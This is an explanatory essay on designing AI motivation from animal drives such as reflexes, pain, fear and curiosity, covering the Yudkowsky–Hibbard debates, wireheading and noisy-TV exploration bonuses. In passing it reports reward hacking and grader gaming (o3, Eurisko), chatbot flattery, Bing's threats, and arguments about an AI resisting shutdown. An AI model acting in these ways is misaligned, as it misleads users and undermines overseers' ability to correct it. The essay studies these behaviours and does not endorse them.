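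Reflexes tend to have little context sensitivity, meaning that they change little when the reason for them no longer holds. Kuehn and Haddadin's arm would pull back from a hot cup even if its job were to carry the cup to someone. In *ReflexArc*, the training that stops the main network from cancelling useful withdrawals also stops it from cancelling mistaken ones.

*Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (2024) argues that artificial pain sensors with fixed responses can misjudge hazards when conditions change. But sensors with adjustable thresholds can become too sensitive. After one painful press, Qiu and colleagues' robot hand withdrew from a later press after 0.06 seconds, so it would presumably also withdraw from a 0.21-second press, which it had rightly ignored before.

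A learned fear can spread to harmless states in a similar way. Intrinsic fear labels every state within the fear radius as dangerous, whether or not it contributed to the disaster. Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples also exaggerates the risk. Suppose one kind of state makes up 1% of the dangerous examples and 1% of the safe ones, and safe examples outnumber dangerous ones 1,000 to 1 before balancing. The real chance that such a state precedes disaster is about 0.1%, but the network will learn to output about 50%.

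Learned fear fades for different reasons in animals and in DQN agents. An animal usually loses its fear after repeatedly meeting the feared thing without harm. If it always stays away, its fear persists because it never learns that the danger has gone. A plain DQN agent forgets a danger because it has stayed away from it. Intrinsic fear prevents this by keeping the dangerous examples permanently, but the agent's fear, like an animal's, can then outlast the danger. If someone fences off the edge of the hill, the agent will probably keep avoiding it.

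### Which tasks suit a reflex

A reflex is most useful when harm arrives before a planner can respond and an unnecessary withdrawal does little harm. The burglar alarm calculation applies here too, with the loss from a missed burglar replaced by S, the extra damage that reacting at once prevents in a real collision. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a slower planner raises no false alarms, the reflex is worth having when the share of triggers that are real collisions is above F / (F + S).

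When a robot hand reaches into a cluttered shelf, a withdrawal reflex might save $50 if the trigger is real and cost only $1 if it is false, because the hand can reach in again. The reflex is then worth having if more than about 2% of its triggers are real. If the same hand is carrying boiling soup past a child, a false trigger might cost $500 on average because the sudden jerk could spill the soup. With the same $50 saving, about 91% of triggers would have to be real. That robot should plan a slower route and keep its grip when something brushes its arm.

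Most software doesn't have to react within a few milliseconds. A program about to delete a company's files can check first, so its designer can block irreversible commands until the check is complete. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a machine able to reason about damage in this way would not need pain.

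## The case for leaving pain, pleasure and self-interest out: Yudkowsky's 2001 design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought designers should copy very little of animal motivation. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is about how to build an AI that benefits people by making and carrying out plans in the real world. In the fourth chapter, he argues that a machine will feel pain, seek revenge or act selfishly only if someone builds those traits in, though people expect them in any intelligent mind.

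*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the 2001 document's account of what a friendly AI should aim for. In a June 2006 mailing-list message headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer espoused the 2001 document's ideas and accepted that others could fairly cite it as an example of what not to do. Six days later, he wrote that he could hardly think of a correct positive proposal in it, but maintained that some of its criticisms of other methods still held. The fourth chapter is mostly criticism, so readers have to judge it by its arguments.

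### A punch in the nose

A person punched in the nose feels a rush of adrenaline, makes fists and usually hits back. In Yudkowsky's account, a newly built AI would shift its attention to the unexpected bad event, but nothing else would happen automatically. A very inexperienced AI might decide not to stand in that spot again. An AI that knew more about people would realise that the attacker could punch it wherever it stood, so it would look for a way to block the next punch, change the attacker's mind or remove the motive. It might also consider whether there was a good reason to punch it.

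An AI would find hitting back a surprisingly hard idea to invent, because the only obvious effect of a punch is to harm a human, which the AI has no reason to want. To see the point, it would have to understand that the attacker meant to harm it in particular, that two people can be opponents in the way chess players are, and that people are less likely to attack someone who retaliates.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first of these with an AI that manages a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to do it well. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that it has become worse at predicting congestion, but it may not recognize the removal as an attack on itself, rather than on its memory or the city's traffic.

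An AI that understood all this might still decide that retaliating wasn't worth the risk, since onlookers might demand its destruction. It would treat retaliation as a subgoal, to be pursued only when it expected that to serve its other goals. A person with a retaliation instinct can want to hit back even when it will do no good.

According to Yudkowsky, humans have the instinct because human thought is slow and because the instinct evolved long before general reasoning did. Genes can build a reflex in small steps, but as far as anyone knows they can't store an abstract belief such as "punching back changes what other people expect".

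### What an instinct would save

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that had once worked out when to retaliate could recheck its reasoning each time and still respond as fast as a person. He puts the speed of neurons at 200 steps a second, so a person who reacts in a fifth of a second has time for only about 40 steps in a row. The brain compensates by running some hundred trillion synapses in parallel and by working out many responses in advance. A 2 GHz processor gets through 400 million clock cycles in the same fifth of a second. Yudkowsky guesses that an instinct would make the AI's response only 0.01% to 1% faster, because most of the time goes into planning the movement or choosing the words.

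In exchange, the AI would lose context sensitivity. It would sometimes hit back when its reasoning would have told it not to, and by its present goals those cases are losses. Suppose the instinct saves an amount S each time, and misfires in a fraction q of cases at a cost of C. It is worth having only if

S > qC.

By Yudkowsky's reasoning, an AI usually wouldn't give itself instincts for the sake of efficiency, as some people had argued it would. If an instinct to punch saves a millisecond worth a hundredth of a cent, and a mistaken punch costs $10,000, the instinct is worth having only if it misfires less than once in 100 million times.

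The calculation changes when milliseconds matter more, as they did for the humanoid robot whose arm hit a box about twice as hard after a 20-millisecond delay. Comparing clock speeds also overstates the machine's advantage, since one tick does very little and a decision may take billions of operations. Yudkowsky pictured an AI with 32 fast processors, but today's large neural networks run on hardware that does thousands of calculations at once, which makes them more like the brain.

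A language model that writes 100 words a second would need five seconds to recheck its reasoning in 500 words, but can start replying immediately if it skips this step. Training has already stored many ready responses in the network's connections. Yudkowsky expected only slow brains to need this kind of advance preparation, but it can make a machine insensitive to context for the same reason.

### Taking pain apart

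Yudkowsky treats pain as several mechanisms that evolution combined in one system, and argues that an AI could perform the function of each by reasoning. In the main example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe.

| Job | What pain does in a person | What the AI does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Makes the behaviour that led to the injury less likely | Gives less priority to the processes that distracted it, and more to those that had suggested watching the floor |
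| Damage signal | Makes the toe hurt when the person puts weight on it | Works out that weight will worsen the break and make it harder to cross other rooms |
| Shift of attention | Forces the injury into the person's thoughts | Notices an unexpected setback and looks for the cause |
| Pressure to find relief | Continues until the pain stops | Plans to get the toe repaired as soon as possible |

The fall is bad for the AI only because it gets in the way of a goal. But Yudkowsky keeps something like Simon's interrupt, since the AI's attention still has to shift when something goes wrong.

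Deliberate feedback has some advantages over pain. Pain can continue when there is nothing left to learn and no way to escape it, and in extreme cases it can drive a person insane. An AI could stop the feedback once it had learned the lesson. It could also look for parts of its thinking that had nearly solved a problem and improve those, which pleasure and pain do not do. Yudkowsky thinks automatic feedback evolved because animals needed it before they could reason, and that reasoning evolved later on top of it.

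However, deliberate feedback works only if the AI correctly identifies what went wrong. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a related objection. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argues that reasoning grows out of reinforcement learning, because a learner has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. Yudkowsky replied the next day that reinforcement instead comes out of reasoning, because an agent that keeps updating its beliefs about which actions achieve its goals will favour the ones that worked.

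Developers have mostly relied on automatic feedback to give machines their abilities. When they train a language model, an algorithm adjusts billions of connections according to a numerical error or reward, and the model doesn't diagnose its own mistakes. Once trained, though, the model can do much of what Yudkowsky described. If a program it has written crashes, it can find the cause by reasoning, fix it and make a note to avoid the same mistake, without anything that works like pain.

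### Judging a plan by present goals

Some of Yudkowsky's critics argued that any agent will eventually wirehead, because it will come to value the indicator of its success more than success itself. Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a success counter must replace the goal, the agent's belief about the counter should in turn replace the counter.

The main reply is that an agent judges a plan by the goals it has when it makes the plan. Suppose a medical AI has the goal of curing patients and keeps a count of its cures. One plan cures 100 people, while another cures nobody and sets the counter to a billion. The AI values the first plan at 100 and the second at zero. It can predict that its future self would rate the billion count very highly, but it chooses between the plans using its current goal.

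This works only if the AI's goal is about patients. If it is about the counter, the second plan wins easily. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and let r be its average reward without the box, where the maximum is 1. Looking for the box and using it is worth at least p. Doing without it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore choose the box once

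p > 1 / (2 − r).

When r is 0.8, that happens if the agent assigns a probability above 83% to the box existing, and exploration can raise that probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns a model of the world and calculates the value of an outcome from that model, not directly from what it observes. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner who wants the dogs to be well while they are out of sight in the kitchen, and does not want to be fooled about it. The paper demonstrates the approach on two simple cases and does not prove that it works for agents in general. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some goals, such as perceiving a high reward, directly favour self-delusion.

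Yudkowsky's argument is therefore less reassuring about a trained model, whose goals nobody wrote down, than about an agent that already has the right goals. The late version of o3 broke its promises when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it may have come to value the grader's approval. An agent with that goal would also judge its plans by its present goals, and might well endorse tampering with the grader.

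### Self-interest as something added

Yudkowsky thinks people often assume that any mind will put itself first because evolution selected mainly among individuals and so built human instincts around the individual. A designer can give an AI a goal that concerns people and doesn't mention the AI. If asked about its own welfare, such an AI might reply, "The welfare of what?" Yudkowsky distinguishes it from an unselfish person, who has personal interests but sets them aside.

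The AI would still look after itself, as people look after a computer they need for work, and this can look selfish. As Hibbard notes, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents will try to preserve their goals and stop others from corrupting them. An AI that manages traffic has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't manage traffic while it is off. But if its goal is people's welfare and a replacement would serve them better, it has no separate interest in staying on.

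Leaving out self-interest isn't enough to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky points out that a traffic controller whose only goal is smooth traffic might run over pedestrians to save time, because nothing in its goals counts against doing so. Kindness doesn't appear by default either. Any intelligent agent can see the use of cooperating with people who can help or harm it, but that reason disappears once it is far more powerful than they are, so any loyalty that lasts beyond that point has to come from the designer.

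Yudkowsky also argues for caution among designers who suspect that some selfishness would be useful. Other instincts limit human selfishness, and nobody knows how to copy all of them. A machine that valued only itself would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. Adding self-interest to an AI later should also be easier than removing it.

### Hibbard's machines that love people

Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2001) opposes self-interest in machines, warning in the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* that it would be very dangerous to give them any values in their own interests. But Hibbard does want them to have an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Hibbard rejects fixed laws, such as the three Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could find loopholes in them.

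Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines as a source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done. Hibbard saw a danger in rewarding average happiness. If one person's happiness is 2 and another's is 8, the average is 5, and it rises to 8 if the first person dies. He thought the machine should instead be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

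Yudkowsky thought the plan would end in disaster. In a 2003 exchange that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy the reward as well as people would. The machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to make them. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky changed the example to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. He compared the problem to a possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

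Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, calls this a contradiction, because it describes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could tell them apart but could still count both as smiles. Suppose its training examples label three human smiles as positive and a dozen dogs, cats, cars and boats as negative. Both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels, so the examples don't determine which rule the machine learns. More intelligence wouldn't help, because a machine that had learned the second rule would be applying it correctly.

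By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a message of June 2006, he replaced the hard-wired recognition of happiness with two learning processes. One would learn to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn to behave in ways that produced happiness. A week later, he added that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, because the machine could get its reward from tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" instead of from tiny smiling faces.

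Hibbard was right that a capable machine would understand the difference between smileys and happiness. Any leading language model can explain why filling a galaxy with smileys wouldn't make people happy. But a machine can know what people want without being rewarded for providing it. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents could see that a partner was hungry and still let it starve.

Hibbard's two-part design also resembles how developers now train chatbots, using rewards from a network that predicts people's ratings. Chatbots trained this way have learned to flatter users, because people tend to rate flattery well. This is a mild example of reward hacking, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) discusses alongside the smiley dispute. People can notice flattery and retrain the model, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that nobody could correct any longer, and present systems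 don't settle what would happen in that case.

The two positions later moved closer together. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), which lists affiliations with both MIRI and Wisconsin, credits Yudkowsky's early warnings and proposes that machines learn human values statistically. It also suggests that people at one time should judge outcomes at a later time, so a plan to make everyone happy by altering their brains would have to satisfy people as they were before the change. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about present goals to the people the machine serves.

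### Waser's emotions that a machine can't switch off

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, thinks Yudkowsky leaves out the part of human motivation that makes people safe. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Waser argues that a moral sense restrains people more than reasoning does. Guilt and shame work because people can't remove them, even when they have a clever excuse. Waser would therefore give a machine moral emotions that it can't modify and that can overrule its calculations. One would be an aversion to having no equals, because an agent without equals has little need to cooperate.

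Waser's best evidence comes from Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by the value of what they discovered. One rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually put some of the code where the program could not change it. The episode supports protecting the part of a system that judges success, but it is little evidence on whether that part should resemble guilt.

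Waser also objects to a single top-level goal. Yudkowsky's design made friendliness the only ultimate goal and derived everything else from it. According to Waser, that works only if the goal never contradicts itself and nothing can replace it, by accident or by attack. One advantage of a human-like design is that people know much more about minds like their own. Waser concedes that the resemblance could also mislead designers, since humans can't rewrite themselves completely but a machine might.

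Yudkowsky and Waser partly agree about fixed responses. *Creating Friendly AI* recommends a rule against attacking humans even when an attack looks like a good idea, so the rule is deliberately insensitive to context. Suppose an attack is justified in one conflict out of 10,000, and the AI wrongly approves an attack in one out of every 1,000 of the others. It will approve about 11 attacks, and 10 of them will be wrong. A flat prohibition does better unless the one justified attack matters more than all ten mistakes combined. Context sensitivity is therefore valuable only to the extent that the agent's reasoning is reliable, and Yudkowsky mostly assumes this reliability when he argues against a retaliation instinct.

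Waser describes how one might score an action by its effects on other individuals' goals, but reports no working system. Yudkowsky's warning about copying human selfishness without its limits applies equally to guilt or shame, which can also do harm when nothing balances them.

### When the goals come from human text

*Creating Friendly AI* assumes that programmers give the AI its goals. Yudkowsky argues that instincts are complicated mechanisms and very unlikely to appear in a program by themselves. That may be true, but a language model learns by predicting text written by people who had those instincts. To predict what an insulted character will say next, it has to learn how insulted people behave. It can therefore learn vengeful behavior without anyone programming a wish for revenge and without working out that revenge is useful.

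Yudkowsky came close to anticipating this. He mentions in the main text that an AI would have read on the internet that humans punch back, and allows in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might simply retrieve that answer from human literature. He adds that such an AI might just as easily go too far and start choking the attacker, or cry and complain that the attacker didn't love it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot did something like both when it threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him.

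The chatbot had learned a pattern of behaviour that certain conversations could set off. This was neither an instinct nor clearly a subgoal, since the chatbot had no built-in mechanism for retaliation and its threats served no obvious purpose. Researchers have since found representations of emotions inside a language model that affect its behaviour, which suggests that at least some of these patterns involve more than word choice.

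The way language models are trained weakens the conclusion that a designer can leave out self-interest by not adding it. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be untenable to suppress the selfishness of a mind that already had it, and that designers should start with a mind that had none. Developers of language models start with a network that has learned from billions of pages by people with interests of their own, and then train it to be helpful and calm. But the network has also learned from accounts of patient and generous people, so the later training may have less to suppress than Yudkowsky feared. It can strengthen one kind of character the model has already learned to imitate and weaken others.

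## Curiosity as a guide to attention: rewarding agents for what is new

Hunger, pain and fear turn an animal's attention to a problem, but animals also explore when nothing is wrong. Around 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, and they kept playing with them without food or any other reward. Harlow called this intrinsic motivation. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* recounts that once monkeys began to get rewards for playing, they played less on their own initiative than monkeys that got none. These results were hard to explain with Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce bodily needs, and some researchers responded by proposing a drive to explore.

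In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that animals and people are more curious about new stimuli than familiar ones, according to *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* describes two kinds of exploration that Berlyne distinguished. Specific exploration is an attempt to resolve a particular uncertainty, while diversive exploration is a search for anything new, prompted by boredom.

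Moerland and colleagues point out that a curiosity reward depends on the agent's own history rather than on a particular resource. An agent can find something new almost anywhere, even where there is no resource such as food to reward it. This makes curiosity useful to designers whose agents rarely receive ordinary rewards.

### When reward is too rare to learn from

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Until the agent earns its first reward, Q-learning can't learn which actions lead to one, because its estimates start near zero and updates based on rewards of zero keep them there.

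An exploration bonus fills the gap. At each step the agent receives

r = e + i

where e is the ordinary reward from the game and i is a bonus for novelty. (The two simply add up, whereas payment seems to have reduced the monkeys' own interest in the puzzles.) The simplest bonus counts visits, for example i = 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. It pays 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But counting fails when the agent sees the world as images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. The designer needs a measure of how unfamiliar an image is.

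### Paying for prediction errors

One such measure is how badly the agent predicts what happens next. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with rewarding an agent for errors in predicting every pixel. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze would always predict them badly, and so keep being rewarded for watching them, even though the leaves don't affect it. The paper's design is meant to ignore such things.

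1. An encoder network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, φ(s).
2. A second network looks at the lists for two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess teaches the encoder to keep what the agent's actions affect and drop the rest.
3. A third network takes the current list and the chosen action and predicts the next list.
4. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction:

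i = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next) − actual φ(next)‖²

Here η sets the size of the bonus, and the double bars mean squaring the difference between each pair of numbers and adding up the results. The third network keeps training on what the agent sees, so the bonus for familiar places gradually shrinks toward zero.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room 3D maze where the only reward was for finding a vest, at least 270 steps from the start. The agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. When the start was 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in about two-thirds of its training runs. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the curious agent still got a perfect score on the 270-step task, while a version that predicted pixels struggled.

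In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenes it could already predict. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

In a larger test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With an encoder like Pathak's, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though they never received the score as a reward. When one agent controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. The researchers suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers build them to reward exploration. The results are therefore weaker evidence about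 warehouses or offices, which are not designed for that purpose.

### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for surprise can also get reward from random events. The standard illustration is a television that shows static or jumps to a random channel. Burda and colleagues put one in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents that reliably learned to reach the goal without the TV learned far more slowly with it, though some still got there after long training.

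The reward causes this behaviour. Suppose the TV has eight equally likely channels, and the bonus is the surprise of each outcome, measured as −log₂ of its probability. A perfect predictor still gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press yields 3 bits, however long the agent has been watching. If a new room yields 30 bits in total before it becomes familiar, eleven presses yield more than the room. An agent that stays at the TV is maximising its reward correctly. This is reward hacking, because the designer wanted surprise only as a sign that there was something to learn.

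Pathak's encoder doesn't solve this version of the problem. It can ignore leaves because they move regardless of what the agent does, but the picture on this TV changes because the agent pressed a button. Anything the agent can't predict, because its network is too weak or it observes too little, has the same effect even if it isn't truly random.

### Matching a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, avoids predicting the future. The designer creates a "target" network f with random connections and never trains it. It converts any image x into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same image. A second network, g, trains on the images the agent sees and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is its error:

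i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Networks make smaller errors on images like those they have trained on, so a large error suggests that the image is new. To check this, the researchers trained g on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in the training set rose. The agent is no longer rewarded forever for watching a coin flip, because g only has to learn the correct outputs for heads and tails, not predict how the coin will land.

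The researchers compared this bonus with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus on six Atari games with scarce rewards.

| Game | Random network | Prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
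| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In 2018, random network distillation, which gives agents a bonus for novelty, became the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also used novelty bonuses, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

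The prediction-error agent scored only 400 at Montezuma's Revenge because it was drawn to an unintended "noisy TV", a source of randomness in the game. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous button press at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent at a doorway therefore couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

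Once the random-network agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Lipton's intrinsic fear pushes an agent away from near-disasters, but this novelty bonus can draw it toward them, which would be expensive in a physical robot.

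The bonus also didn't help with long-range planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To open the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier ones shut, and the agent rarely did.

Random network distillation only partly solves the noisy TV problem. It removes randomness from the prediction targets, but static still makes the inputs new, since the screen hardly ever shows the same picture twice. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that in a 3D maze with a TV, the TV still produced the highest bonuses, and the method did no better than using no bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a randomly changing number into one room of a four-room maze. The agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained with a goal-directed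 method.

### Paying for progress, and getting bored

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who proposed paying agents for prediction errors in 1990, saw the difficulty and changed the reward a year later. As Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains, the first version assumed that a predictor with a large error would improve. The second pays for the improvement itself:

i = error before learning − error after learning

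Some invented numbers show the difference.

| What the agent watches | Error before | Error after | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar machine | 6 | 4 | 2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error chooses the static, while one rewarded for improving its predictions chooses the machine and leaves when it has nothing more to learn from it. Schmidhuber considers the dark room and the static equally boring, because the agent already predicts the dark room perfectly and will never be able to predict the static. In 2007, the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues also rewarded improvement.

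Burda and colleagues used a random network instead because measuring progress takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale up. The agent has to evaluate its predictor repeatedly, and the difference between two noisy errors may be too small to detect.

Some approximations take less computation. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the agent also estimates how much of its error comes from noise that no learning could remove, and it gets no bonus for that part. If a coin flip counts as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. Once the agent expects that error, it gets no bonus for watching the coin. A noisy TV greatly reduced the number of places that ordinary curious agents visited, but it hardly affected these agents. However, an agent may mistake something difficult for noise and give up on it too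 early.

*From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) mentions another approach, which trains several predictors and rewards the agent when they disagree. After seeing enough flips of a fair coin, the predictors should all give heads a probability of 0.5, so they agree even though they can't reliably predict individual flips.

Animals seem to have limits of this kind. An animal looks at a new object, and its breathing and pupil size may change, but *To know or not to know?* notes that these responses fade quickly with repetition. Animals and people also tend to prefer a middle level of difficulty. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* cites experiments in which infants and macaques attended most to moderately surprising sequences, and adults were most curious about trivia questions when they were moderately unsure of the answer. A reward for learning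 progress would produce this pattern, since very simple and very complex things both offer little to learn. But a fixed preference for moderate surprise would produce it too, so the pattern doesn't show that a brain measures its own progress.

An animal also has other needs, so even one that never tired of watching static would leave when it got hungry. An agent rewarded only for surprise has no competing reason to leave.

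An agent rewarded for novelty can lose skills it has already learned once its surroundings become familiar. Pathak and colleagues trained their Mario agent on the first level and then moved it to the third, where it travelled an average distance of 319. With more training on curiosity alone, that average fell to 97.5, because the agent couldn't get past one difficult point and everything before it soon became familiar. The researchers loosely compare this to boredom. In Berlyne's account, however, a bored animal looks for something new, while this agent had almost no reward left to learn from and gradually forgot how to play.

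### Novelty bonuses in language models

Developers often train language models on maths by letting a model write several answers to a problem, checking the final results with a program, and making the successful answers more likely. The model can learn only from answers it produces, and it tends to settle early on a few familiar approaches. Researchers have therefore tried many bonuses to encourage exploration. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty, rare outcomes, unusual meanings and errors in predicting a random network's output. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports consistent gains from adding a capped term for the model's uncertainty.

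In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar answers, but nearly all of them fell into the same few categories. They then gave the model a bonus for answers it had considered unlikely, measured by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word in the answer. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and the cap is 0.5, correct answers end up between 1 and 1.5 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5. Wrong answers therefore always score below correct ones, and the most confident mistakes score lowest.

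In a model with four billion parameters, a bonus that faded during training raised the average on four maths tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one of them, the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, or about two more problems out of 30. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus constant throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2%.

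Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied random network distillation to a language model's internal activity. When they gave the novelty bonus for every answer, the model could increase its reward by writing "novel garbage". This is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model itself is the source of the novelty, since it can always produce text unlike anything it has written before. They therefore gave the bonus only for correct answers.

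Even then, the bonus slightly lowered maths scores compared with ordinary training, and scores on tests of general knowledge and other skills fell below those of the original model. Punjwani and Goldblum's explanation is that exploration can damage what the model knows outside maths, and the reward, which checks only maths, would not detect or repair the damage.

To solve this, they train separate "explorer" models with the bonus and then discard them. A filter keeps the shortest good solution to each problem, up to 500 per round, and a "student" model learns from these before training on correctness alone. The table shows average scores on five maths tests, and each method had the same number of reinforcement learning updates.

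| Model | Before training | No bonus | Bonus added directly | Separate explorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 34.8 |

The student also avoided the loss of general knowledge. These results fit with those of Dai and colleagues, whose bonus helped when it faded but not when it stayed constant. The bonus that Punjwani and Goldblum added directly was constant. In both cases, the model intended for use did best if it finished training without a novelty bonus.

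Both experiments used small models and problems whose answers a program can check. The separate explorers depend on that check to keep their wrong answers from reaching the student. No program can reliably tell a good new idea from a bad one in an essay or a business plan, so a designer would need some other judge, and the explorers would be rewarded for any bad ideas that judge accepted.

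## Innate drives as a fixed reward system: the proposals of Steven Byrnes and Yann LeCun

Hunger, pain and curiosity each gave designers one kind of reward or penalty to copy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, both describe machines with a set of such drives in a part of the system that learning doesn't change. LeCun expects built-in objectives to make AI controllable, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows which objectives would do so.

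### A brain in two parts

Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series first published in 2022, divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and improve only with experience. In a talk on the series, Byrnes said this subsystem makes up 96% of human brain volume.

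The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a collection of innate drive circuits that work from birth. It runs reflexes, keeps the animal breathing during sleep and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Different circuits can lead similar learners to very different skills. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Adam Marblestone gives the example of squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, and humans, who learn to deceive each other.

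Byrnes thinks both subsystems are older than the vertebrates, and that even fruit flies have both. His model therefore differs from the popular idea of a "lizard brain" with a newer, rational brain on top. He also thinks the steering subsystem is full of instincts, so people are not born as blank slates.

Byrnes also argues that every human motive, including compassion and a sense of justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), one of his arguments is that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice.

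### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

Genes can build a circuit that responds to pain or to a small, skittering shape. A child who gets hurt in a garden shed also comes to fear that shed, but genes can't build a circuit that responds to it in particular, because the cortex learns about sheds from experience and the genome doesn't specify which neurons will represent them.

Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many small predictors, which he calls "thought assessors". Each receives input from the cortex and learns to predict a single signal in the steering subsystem, such as the alarm reaction that makes the heart race.

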